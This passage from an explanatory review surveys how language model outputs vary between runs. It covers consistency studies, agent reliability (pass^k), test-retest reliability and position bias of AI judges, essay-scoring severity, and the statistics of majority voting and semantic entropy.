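Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, found a milder version of this with GPT-5. They gave the model 43 rules for simple software designs, such as "Only students can be enrolled in courses", and asked for six test cases per rule, three that obeyed it and three that broke it. A program then checked whether each test case was valid. Over three runs, GPT-5 produced 247, 251 and 246 valid cases out of 258, or close to 96% each time. Yet the number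 of valid cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 rules, and the cases themselves could differ even when the number stayed the same.

GPT-5 made some of the same mistakes in every run. In all three runs, it misread the rule "A professor cannot teach colleagues", taking "colleagues" to mean all other professors instead of only those who teach the same course.

The clearest evidence comes from asking open models the same questions repeatedly. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked each question in a general knowledge benchmark ten times at three temperatures. They called a model consistent on a question if it chose the same option in at least nine of the ten runs. The table shows the share of questions on which each model was consistent, and its average accuracy, for two small and two medium-sized models.

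| Model | Consistent, temp. 0.3 | Consistent, temp. 0.7 | Consistent, temp. 1.0 | Accuracy, temp. 0.3 | Accuracy, temp. 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 74% | 49% | 34% | 48.5% | 46.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 94% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

At temperature 1, Llama 3 8B gave inconsistent answers to half of the questions, but its accuracy over the ten runs had a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points.

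The reason is that independent changes largely cancel out. If a model gets question i right with probability pᵢ, the standard deviation of its total over Q questions, as a share of the test, is

√(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / Q

If a model is always right or always wrong on 500 questions of a 1,000-question test and has an even chance on the other 500, the variance of its total score is 500 × 0.25 = 125. The standard deviation is about 11 questions, or 1.1 percentage points. The total varies so little because gains on some questions mostly cancel losses on others. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) shows this cancelling. When the researchers reran open models with greedy decoding on 6,596 versions of school maths problems, between 1.2% and 2.3% of the results changed, about as many for the better as for the worse.

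Total scores can still vary widely between runs when a few items carry most of the weight. *When Elo Lies* (2026) scored models on programming contests, using ratings like those for human competitors. Each contest has few problems, and the hard ones affect the rating a great deal. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1,832 points in its first run over eight contests, 1,503 in its second and 1,483 in its third. Kimi K2 stayed between 1,919 and 1,948 on the same contests.

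### Agents and repeated success

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, for instance by searching files, running programs or changing records. Small risks at each step can add up. If each step succeeds 99.5% of the time and a single failure ruins the task, a 20-step task succeeds about 90% of the time.

Repeating a task further increases the risk of at least one failure. If attempts are independent and each has probability p of success, the chance that all k succeed is pᵏ. An agent with a 90% chance per attempt has a 0.9⁵, or about 59%, chance of succeeding five times in a row. Researchers write this measure as pass^k. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, which rises with each additional attempt.

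Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured both on 507 office tasks, such as refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim. Each agent attempted every task 20 times, starting each time with a fresh copy of the company's databases, and a program checked whether the right records, and no others, had changed. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of individual attempts, and on all 20 attempts for 47.5% of the tasks. Kimi-K3, a Chinese open-weight model, succeeded on 57.4% of individual attempts, but on all 20 attempts for only 17.6% of the tasks.

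The formula holds for a single task, but success rates differ between tasks, so putting the average rate into it doesn't reproduce these results. If Claude Opus 5 had had a 66.5% chance on every task, it would have succeeded on all 20 attempts for about 0.03% of the tasks. An agent that always succeeds on half of the tasks and a third of the time on the rest averages 67% and has an all-20 rate of 50%, close to what Li and colleagues observed. Kimi-K3's successes must have been spread more thinly over many tasks. The same was true of a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, which succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks and every time on 11%. Its results were mixed on more than three quarters of the tasks.

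*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports similar differences among the coding agents of autumn 2026. Professional engineers wrote 100 change requests for large software projects, and each agent attempted each request five times. A grading program gave partial credit for incomplete work. In the table, the run-to-run margin is the uncertainty in an agent's average score due to variation between runs, and the last column is the typical standard deviation of the five scores for one task.

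| Model | Average score | Run-to-run margin | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit all five times | Spread within a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | ±1.9 points | 47 | 9 | 13.6 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | ±1.5 points | 36 | 15 | 7.3 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | ±0.4 points | 25 | 1 | 16.9 points |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the steadiest average of the seven models in the study but the least steady results on individual tasks. Of the top two models, Claude Opus 5.5 solved more tasks at least once, and GPT-6 Astra was more consistent. Vrdoljak and colleagues point out that someone who can run several attempts and check them would do better with Opus. Astra would suit someone who needs the first attempt to be right, including anyone who can't check the work.

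An agent can notice and repair an error, so the risk of failure does not necessarily grow with every step. Claude Opus 5.5 took a median of 160 steps and GPT-6 Astra 33, yet their scores were close, and within each model the number of steps had almost no correlation with the score. Whether the agent recovers when something goes wrong seems to matter more. Li and colleagues attribute about 80% of failures, averaged over 14 models, to agents that did not recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search.

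*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compares 15 models on two sets of agent tasks and finds that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while capability improved rapidly.

### What predicts variation

Answers to harder questions are usually less stable. In the ophthalmology study, kappa across all models fell from 0.885 on the easiest questions to 0.853 and then 0.801 on the hardest. Atil and colleagues also found that a model's answers agreed more on tasks where it was more accurate, at least when the prompt included examples.

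Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, report an exception. They ran three older models 100 times per case and found that responses varied less for 90 real cases of rare disease than for 518 medical exam questions. They suggest that a long, complicated case history may limit what a model can plausibly write. However, they compared the meaning of whole responses, so responses with similar discussions could still have ended in different diagnoses.

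Answers that a model can copy from a text vary less than answers it has to construct. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered the same 44 questions about a scientific paper eight times. Answers to questions about facts, such as the paper's publication details, had an average similarity of 0.92, where 1 is the closest possible match. Answers to questions that asked for a justification averaged 0.55.

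**Answer length.** Atil and colleagues found that longer outputs agreed less from run to run, both in the text and in the final answer. Question length matters much less. In the legal study, it had no detectable effect on GPT-4o or Claude and only a weak one on Gemini.

Results for Mixtral 8x7B show how much the set-up can matter. Pinhanez and colleagues told the model to begin its answer with the letter of the option it chose, and in most experiments they cut the output off after three tokens. Mixtral was consistent on 98% to 99% of the questions, even at temperature 1. Atil and colleagues let it write more, and its total agreement ranged from 7% to 85% at temperature zero. They also used different questions and a stricter definition of agreement, which explains part of the gap but probably not all of it.

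**Reasoning.** The numerical experiments showed that a long chain of thought gives two runs more opportunities to diverge, but the runs may still reach the same conclusion. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on 50 of their legal questions. It was unstable on 28% of them (give or take 12 points), even though its temperature was fixed at 1, while GPT-4o was unstable on 43% of the full set at temperature zero. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were also the most consistent on the eye questions, but GPT-5 did poorly there, so reasoning models aren't reliably more consistent. None of these comparisons separates the effect of reasoning from other differences between the models.

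Raising the temperature quickly makes the wording more varied. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini produced distinct texts in about 24% of runs at temperature zero and in almost every run at 0.7. The effect on the chosen answer depends on the model. In trials by Pinhanez and colleagues, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 reduced consistency by 29 points for Llama 3 8B and by 4 points for Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen 2.5 72B was more consistent at temperature 1 than Llama 3 8B was at 0.3.

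Many users can't adjust the temperature. The chatbot websites that Xiao and colleagues tested had no setting for it, and even developers can't change it for GPT-5.

### How many runs are needed

Counting how often an answer comes back gives only an estimate of its true frequency. If a model gives an answer with probability p, and n independent runs are used to estimate it, the 95% margin of error is approximately

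m = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Solving for n gives the number of runs needed for a given margin:

n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) / m²

The frequency of an answer is hardest to estimate when it appears in half of all runs. Estimating it to within 20 percentage points then takes about 25 runs, to within 10 points about 100, and to within 5 points nearly 400. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs. An answer that appears in 90% of runs needs only about 35 for a margin of 10 points.

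By this formula, even 20 runs leave a wide margin of error. GPT-4o split 12 to 8 on the Colorado privacy law, which puts the frequency of the more common verdict at 60%, plus or minus 21 points. The true figure could be anywhere from 39% to 81%, so the 20 runs don't establish which verdict the model gives more often.

The formula fails when all the runs agree, because it gives a margin of zero. It is better to find the lowest true frequency at which the answer would still have a 5% chance of appearing in every run. That frequency is 55% for five identical answers, 74% for ten and 86% for twenty. It takes 59 identical answers to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the model gives a different one less than 5% of the time.

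Rating a model as a whole also requires enough questions. Xiao and colleagues calculated that with 150 questions and a success rate of 80%, the margin of error would be 6.4 points. Asking the same 150 questions more often would not remove that uncertainty, since a different 150 might be easier or harder. For the coding agents, Vrdoljak and colleagues found that the choice of tasks added two to ten times as much uncertainty to the average score as variation between runs did.

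## Test-retest reliability of AI judgments and scores

People often use language models to measure things, for example by having one grade an essay, pick the better of two chatbot replies, sort texts into categories or predict how someone would respond to a survey. They do this because human graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic methods mostly count the words that a text shares with a reference answer, which penalises correct answers that are worded differently. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) used a model to grade 34 models on 9,045 questions, each with a list as its answer. The grading model checked the lists item by item, and on a sample of 571 lists its scores correlated at 0.965 with those of human graders. But deciding whether "NE Patriots" means "New England Patriots" leaves little room for opinion, less than most grading does.

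A researcher who retests a human rater has to wait until the rater has forgotten the first scores, and by then the rater's mood or tiredness may have changed. A researcher can retest a model immediately, because it keeps no memory of earlier requests unless the software around it supplies one. Lin points out that such a retest measures the spread of a model's outputs, whereas a human retest usually measures whether a trait or opinion is stable over time. Lin advises against retesting on chatbot websites, where memory features and custom instructions can carry over between runs. Researchers can keep adding runs until the average score is precise enough, for instance to within 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

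### Reliable judges that favour a position

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 models from nine providers as judges of other models' answers, and retested 17 of them. The judges saw a question with two answers and chose the better one. The questions came from two sets. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons between chatbot replies, includes experts' preferences for reference, and allows ties. JudgeBench has 350 harder pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. Each judge evaluated every pair three to five times at temperature zero, with the answers shown in both orders and response caching off. The researchers also switched off or limited built-in reasoning in models that have it.

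On MT-Bench, Krippendorff's alpha across the runs averaged 0.944 and ranged from 0.888 to 0.992. On average, about 97% of a judge's individual verdicts matched its majority verdict. Reliability was lower on JudgeBench, where alpha averaged 0.913 and was lowest, at 0.840, for GLM-5.

The researchers also tested whether the judges favoured an answer because of its position. They measured position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons won by the answer in the first position, so scores range from 0 for a judge with no preference to 0.5 for one that always picks the same position. The table shows seven of the judges, with alpha and bias figures for MT-Bench. The last two columns give the share of pairs on which swapping the answers changed the verdict.

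| Judge | Test-retest alpha | Position bias | Changed by swapping, MT-Bench | Changed by swapping, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.960 | 0.008 | 7.4% | 14.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
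| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the two most repeatable judges in the study, and they also had the strongest position bias. Qwen almost always picked the same winner when given the same comparison twice, but swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on nearly one pair in five, and on more than one in three in JudgeBench.

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also reliable, with an alpha above 0.95, but they had little position bias (below 0.04). A judge can therefore be highly repeatable with or without a position bias.

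The bias figures for Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash are about twice the maximum their swap results would allow if every comparison had a winner. When a judge picks the same answer in both orders, each position gets one win, so a judge that changes its verdict on 18.9% of pairs can have a bias of at most 0.095. Ties may account for the difference, or the researchers may have calculated the bias differently. The share of changed verdicts is easier to interpret, but it includes ordinary run-to-run variation. MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict after a swap almost as often as Qwen but hardly favoured either position overall. It was also the least repeatable judge, so some of those changes would probably have occurred without a swap.

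Telling the two effects apart requires both repeating runs and swapping the order of the answers. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs. If alpha is above 0.95, they advise checking for position bias before calling the judge reliable. They used a single prompt template, and their results may not hold for the same models with reasoning switched on.

### Why estimates of self-agreement differ

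Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found much lower reliability. They ran three open models three times on the same items at a temperature of 0.6. The models judged whether summaries were factually consistent with their source texts in one task and compared chatbot conversations from MT-Bench in another. No model reached an alpha of 0.8, a common threshold for good agreement, on either task.

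In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems of Large Language Models*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) combined 12 models with three prompts and had each combination judge 534 items five times at temperature zero. The tasks included deciding whether a chatbot's reply was harmful and whether two statements meant the same thing. Each combination's repeated judgments agreed at least 95.54% of the time.

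| Study | Judgment | Temperature | Runs | Agreement with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | Better of two replies, or a tie (MT-Bench) | 0 | 3–5 | alpha 0.89–0.99 |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Better of two conversations, or a tie (MT-Bench) | 0.6 | 3 | alpha 0.27–0.56 |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Summary consistent with its source, or not | 0.6 | 3 | alpha 0.33–0.79 |
| Biskupski and Kleber | One of two labels, such as harmful or not | 0 | 5 | at least 95.54% |

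Part of the gap comes from the choice of measure. Qwen3-32B, the most reliable model in *Rating Roulette*, gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs on 61.3% of items. On the rest, at most one of the three pairs of runs can have matched, so pairwise agreement was no higher than 74%. After correction for chance, the same verdicts give an alpha of 0.563. Biskupski and Kleber's figure changes less after this correction. Their items were split about evenly between two labels, so chance agreement was around 50%, and 95.54% agreement corresponds to a chance-corrected value of about 0.91. The gap remains large whichever measure is used.

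**Temperature.** Temperature probably explains much of that difference. Both studies used MT-Bench, but Norman and colleagues found an average alpha of 0.944 at temperature zero, while the best model in Haldar and Hockenmaier's study reached only 0.563 at 0.6. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the models and prompts differed and Haldar and Hockenmaier used only the 761 comparisons that at least two people had rated.

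Haldar and Hockenmaier also switched sampling off, and report that this made the judges less accurate. On the summaries, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points compared with the average single run. But for each model the drop was no larger than the standard deviation across its three sampled runs, so this is only weak evidence that switching sampling off reduces accuracy.

Reliability varied with the task and the rating scale. Qwen3-32B's alpha was 0.79 for checking summaries and 0.56 for comparing conversations. A summary check has two possible verdicts and can be checked against the source text, while a comparison of conversations has three possible verdicts and depends partly on taste. When rating summaries from 1 to 5, two of the three models were fairly consistent about coherence and factual accuracy, but none was reliable about fluency.

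Biskupski and Kleber began with 37 models and retested only the 12 that had done best on formatting, correctness and speed, which would tend to favour judges that find the items easy. Greater repeatability did not indicate a stronger judge. Gemma 2 9B agreed with itself more often than the much larger Llama 3.3 70B or GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o's verdicts were the most accurate in the study.

### An audit of essay scores

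Numerical scores can show whether a judge is strict or lenient, which a choice between two answers cannot. A judge might give essays nearly the same scores each time and rank them sensibly, yet mark all of them far too low. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, looked for such errors with methods that exam boards use on human markers.

Twelve models scored 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 were practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. The models scored them in Portuguese on five skills, each worth up to 200 points, for a total of 1,000. The other 1,400 were English essays from four writing tasks, and two trained people had scored each one independently. Each model scored every essay at least three times at a temperature of 0.7, except for one model that did not score the English essays. The study took 110,571 requests and cost about $460.

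Sunkavalli pre-registered the study's hypotheses and decision rules before collecting data. The record of the pre-registration date is in the author's own files, and no outside body has confirmed it.

The table gives the results for the Brazilian essays. The second column shows how far each judge's average score was from the average human score. The last column gives the root-mean-square error after averaging three runs. This measures the typical error, with extra weight on large misses.

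| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 165 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 165 |
| Qwen3-32B | −55 | 0.49 | 166 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 170 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 | 167 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 | 186 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 | 204 |
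| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | 210 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 |

The most lenient and most severe judges were 219 points apart on the same essays. Their correlations with the human scores were almost the same, because a constant difference in scores doesn't affect a correlation. A school that chose its grader by correlation alone would not find out how lenient or severe that grader was.

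The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and little is known about who gave them, so they are a weak standard for calling a judge too strict. The 219-point gap between judges doesn't depend on them. The English essays allow a better comparison with people because two trained raters scored them. The raters' averages differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the scale, depending on the task, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33%. Eleven judges will naturally span a wider range than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, which were 8 to 15 times larger for the judges.

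Rewording the scoring instructions left the judges' order of severity largely intact in Portuguese but changed it considerably in English. A school therefore can't assume that a judge's severity under one set of instructions will carry over to another.

#### Repeated runs and different judges

In Sunkavalli's analysis of the Brazilian scores, differences between essays accounted for 56.7% of the variance and differences in severity between judges for 16.7%. Another 14.3% came from judges disagreeing about particular essays, and only 7.8% from repeated runs by the same judge. For nine of the twelve judges, a single run was enough for a reliability of 0.80, and the other three needed two. The temperature setting accounted for much of the remaining variation, from 38% to 100% depending on the judge. Severity barely changed at temperature zero, moving by no more than 9 points for any of the 11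 judges tested at that setting.

Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) found that scores varied less when one AI judge repeated them than when different judges gave them. Their study, *MÖVE*, is a benchmark of models for German public administration. GPT-4o mini scored the same outputs ten times at temperature zero with a fixed seed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores for a single output had an average standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05, depending on the criterion. Across three different judges, the average standard deviation was 0.10 to 0.22, two to four times as large.

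The judges applied different standards when rating whether an answer was faithful to its source. GPT-4o mini rejected answers unless the source explicitly stated the causal link, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted reasonable inferences. Rerunning either judge would not have exposed this difference.

#### Why averaging did not make the scores accurate

Averaging several runs reduces only the random part of a judge's error. If b is the judge's average offset from the human scores, d its typical disagreement about particular essays once the offset is removed, σ the standard deviation between runs and k the number of runs, then

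typical error = √(b² + d² + σ²/k)

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the typical error after three runs was 243 points, or about 59,000 when squared. The offset of 189 points accounts for about 35,700 of this. The variance between runs averaged 1,877 across all judges, and averaging three runs reduces it to about 626. The remaining 22,700 or so comes from disagreement about particular essays, including any errors in the human scores. On these figures, the typical error would be about 246 points with one run and 242 with infinitely many.

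On the English essays, Sunkavalli compared the best judge's error with the typical difference between the two trained raters. Even with averaging, the error was smaller than that difference on only one of the four tasks.

In *Rating Roulette*, by contrast, taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy on the summaries by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points over an average single run. Those judges varied far more between runs, so there was more random error to remove. A majority vote is likely to correct a judge's occasional errors, but it makes a wrong verdict more likely on any summary the judge usually gets wrong.

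Correcting the offset requires human scores. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's offset from 100 human-scored essays and subtracted it, which reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 to 160 points on average. Using only ten essays reduced it to 167.

The correction matters most when scores decide who passes. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays would have passed on the human score but failed under Nova Lite. After the correction, this fell to 10%, but another 16% would have passed despite a failing human score. Sunkavalli concludes that no judge in the study was fit to make such decisions unaided.

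Subtracting a fixed number from a judge's scores can't fully correct them, because some judges compress the scale by scoring good essays more strictly than weak ones. All 11 judges did this on two of the four English tasks. The effect was absent on another task and mostly ran in the opposite direction on the fourth.

### Version changes and a 20-essay check

Sunkavalli also compared newer models with their predecessors on the same Brazilian essays. All five comparisons showed a change in severity too large to attribute to chance.

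| Change of model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The shifts didn't follow a trend even within one model family. Claude Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much stricter with the next. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups of equal ability, the second group would have scored lower by about three quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores. All the models ran on one commercial platform, Amazon Bedrock, so the study can't separate changes in the models from changes in how the platform ran them.

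Sunkavalli had expected the usual statistics to miss such shifts, with severity changing while agreement with the human scores stayed the same. But agreement changed in four of the five comparisons. The results also did not support another prediction, that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with humans.

Users can catch such shifts cheaply by keeping a fixed set of essays (an anchor set) and scoring it again whenever the model may have changed. Subtracting each essay's old score from its new one removes the differences in quality between essays, and a paired t-test then shows whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain. The method needs no human scores, and users can store the old model's scores in case that model becomes unavailable. During the study, Claude Sonnet 4's provider closed the model to accounts like Sunkavalli's before the English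 essays were due.

Sunkavalli simulated this check with the existing data, averaging three runs per essay. With 20 essays, it detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time and raised a false alarm in about 5% of cases. Detecting the 19-point change in Claude Opus took about 100 essays, because the change in score varied from essay to essay, with a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points depending on the pair of models. Even at 47 points, the average over 20 essays has a standard error of 10.5 points, so a 19-point shift is less than two standard errors. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 4.7 points, and the same shift is about four standard errors.

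Tracking agreement with human scores was less sensitive. With 20 essays, it detected the 133-point shift in Claude Sonnet 77% of the time. It also doesn't show whether the new version is stricter or more lenient, which a user needs to know to correct the scores.

### Simulated survey answers

Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations ...*, Huang and Lee (2026) gave three models short profiles of 340 respondents to the 2022 General Social Survey in the United States. Each profile listed the person's age, sex, education, income, religion and party identification. The models predicted how each person had answered two questions about vaccines, ten times at a temperature of 0.2.

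A model's reliability can differ considerably between two questions on the same subject. Across the ten runs, GPT-5.4-mini had an alpha of 0.600 on whether vaccines are safe and 0.769 on confidence in the government's oversight of COVID-19 vaccine safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had alphas of 0.970 and 0.972 on the first question, and both had at least 0.976 on the second.

GPT-5.4-mini's alpha of 0.600 is low partly because the model distinguished so little between respondents. Its most frequent predictions used only two of the five possible answers. It predicted that 68% of people would agree strongly that vaccines are safe and that everyone else would agree. If single runs were split in the same way, two of them would match 56% of the time by chance, and an alpha of 0.600 would correspond to raw agreement of about 83% rather than 60%.

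Claude Sonnet 4.6's steadier predictions were far from the real answers. It predicted that 34% of respondents would disagree that vaccines are safe, but only 4% did. Its errors were largest for Republicans, whose answers it missed by an average of 1.6 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.6 for Democrats. Gemini 3 Flash's predictions were just as repeatable and almost correct on average, but it predicted the same answer for 63% of respondents.

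## What agreement between runs says about correctness

If two runs, or an old and a new version of a model, give different answers to a question that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. People can know this even when they can't check the answers. If the answers match, they may still both be wrong, as shown by the judges that were highly repeatable but had a strong position bias.

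The rule applies only where there is a single right answer. If two runs recommend different holiday destinations, both recommendations may be good. In the appeals cases on which the judges had disagreed, a changed verdict shows that the model has only a weak preference for one side, not that either run was wrong.

### The square-root cap

Disagreement also limits how accurate a model can be. Suppose two runs over the same 100 questions disagree on 19 of them. On each of those 19, at most one of the two answers is right, so at least 19 of the 200 answers are wrong and the average accuracy of the two runs is at most 90.5%.

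Probabilities give a slightly tighter limit. Let q₁, q₂, … qₖ be the probabilities with which a model gives each possible answer to a question. Two independent runs both give answer i with probability qᵢ², so the probability that they agree is

A = q₁² + q₂² + … + qₖ²

One of these terms belongs to the right answer. If the model gives the right answer with probability p, then p² is part of the sum, and none of the other terms is negative. Therefore p² ≤ A, or

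p ≤ √A

Accuracy can't exceed the square root of agreement, so agreement of 81% caps accuracy at 90%, and agreement of 50% caps it at 71%. The cap also applies to average agreement and average accuracy over a whole test, because an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average. A model comes close to the cap only if its errors are spread over many different wrong answers. With two options there is only one wrong answer, so agreement of 81% limits accuracy to 89.4%.

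Agreement between runs sets no lower limit on accuracy, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has 100% agreement and 0% accuracy.

Test theory, the statistics behind exams and psychological tests, has a parallel result for numerical scores. It splits each score X into a stable part T, which is the average score the model would give that item over endless runs, and a random error E. The reliability r is the share of the variance in scores that comes from T, and it equals the correlation between two runs. The random error has no correlation with the true quality Y of the item, so

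corr(X, Y) = √r × corr(T, Y) ≤ √r

A reliability of 0.81 thus allows a correlation with the truth of up to 0.90, but the correlation can also be zero, because T is only the score the model tends to give and may be unrelated to the truth. In the essay audit, most judges had a single-run reliability of at least 0.80, which allows a correlation of 0.89 with the human scores, but no judge's correlation exceeded 0.56. Noise in the human scores probably explains part of that gap.

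### An example with 100 questions

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two options each. On 60 of them it gives the right answer 95% of the time. On another 25 it gives the wrong answer 95% of the time, perhaps because it learned a common misconception. On the last 15 it gives each answer half the time. A single run gets 57 + 1.25 + 7.5 = 65.75 questions right on average, an accuracy of about 66%. Two runs agree on about 84% of the questions, which caps accuracy at 92%, far above the actual 66%.

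A user who can't check answers might trust only those that come back the same every time. The table shows the average result.

| Number of runs | Questions with the same answer every time | Share of those answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84 | 68.7% |
| 5 | 67 | 70.3% |
| 10 | 51 | 70.6% |
| 20 | 30 | 70.6% |

An answer repeated in all five runs has a 70% chance of being right, compared with 66% for a single answer, and more runs barely increase that chance. Repetition filters out the 15 questions on which the model splits evenly, but it can't distinguish the 60 the model usually gets right from the 25 it usually gets wrong, because the model is equally steady on both. The chance of being right therefore can't exceed 60/85, or 70.6%. Extra runs mostly reduce the number of questions with unanimous answers, since a stray answer eventually turns up even on the steady questions.

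Taking the majority answer of five runs gives an accuracy of only 67.5%, because losses on the 25 questions offset part of the gains on the 60.

A near-even split is more informative. About 11 of the 100 questions will split three to two, and the model has no preference on about nine of those. The majority answer after a three-to-two split is right only 53% of the time, so the user has good reason not to rely on either answer.

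### Why reruns are not independent witnesses

Unanimity among five people would be much stronger evidence. If each were right 65.75% of the time and their errors on any given question were independent, a unanimous answer would be right with a probability of

0.6575⁵ / (0.6575⁵ + 0.3425⁵) = 96%

Five runs of the model in the example reach only 70%, because every run is biased toward the same answers. On each of the 25 misleading questions, each run has a 95% chance of making the same error.

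Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the agreement on wrong answers comes from fixed leanings of this kind in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. They estimated how often a model gave each answer to a question, then simulated runs by drawing answers independently at those frequencies. For five open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families, the simulated runs agreed on wrong answers about as much as the real runs. For GPT-4.1, the simulated runs reproduced 81% to 93% of that agreement on multiple-choice science questions and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics. The rest could come from leanings that differed from prompt to prompt, because the GPT-4.1 runs came from many people who wrote their own prompts.

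Repeated runs of a model on the same question sample from the same distribution of answers. More runs give a better estimate of the model's most common answer, but they provide no evidence from outside the model about whether that answer is correct.

### Majority voting

Agreement can still be useful. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write 40 separate solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer, a method they called self-consistency. They reasoned that a hard problem usually has several routes to its one right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers. With Google's PaLM 540B, self-consistency raised accuracy on GSM8K school maths problems from 56.5% for a single greedy answer to 74.4%.

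The right answer can win a vote over many runs with less than half the votes. If a model gives the right answer in 30% of runs and no wrong answer in more than 10%, the vote is almost always right, but it is almost always wrong if one wrong answer comes up in 45% of runs.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) shows both effects. It took 64 samples per problem from two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama 3 8B, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the problems for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The average rose because a few problems gained a lot, up to 66 or 70 points. Even in the group of problems with the highest agreement, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%,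 which was lower than in Llama's low-agreement group. Bahuguna found no explanation for this.

Giving more weight to runs in which the model seems more confident doesn't appear to help. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares seven such methods with plain majority voting, using eight models and five benchmarks. The weighted vote did not do significantly better in any of the 280 combinations.

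### Semantic entropy and its blind spot

Votes are hard to count when answers are whole sentences. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by grouping answers by meaning. Their method samples about ten answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. It then computes

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

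where P(c) is the share of answers in group c. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69. When the researchers asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D, so the entropy was high.

The AUROC measures how well entropy detects errors. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so a useless measure scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Across the study's 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning. The method can make mistakes when it groups answers by meaning. In one case, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and flagged a correct date as doubtful.

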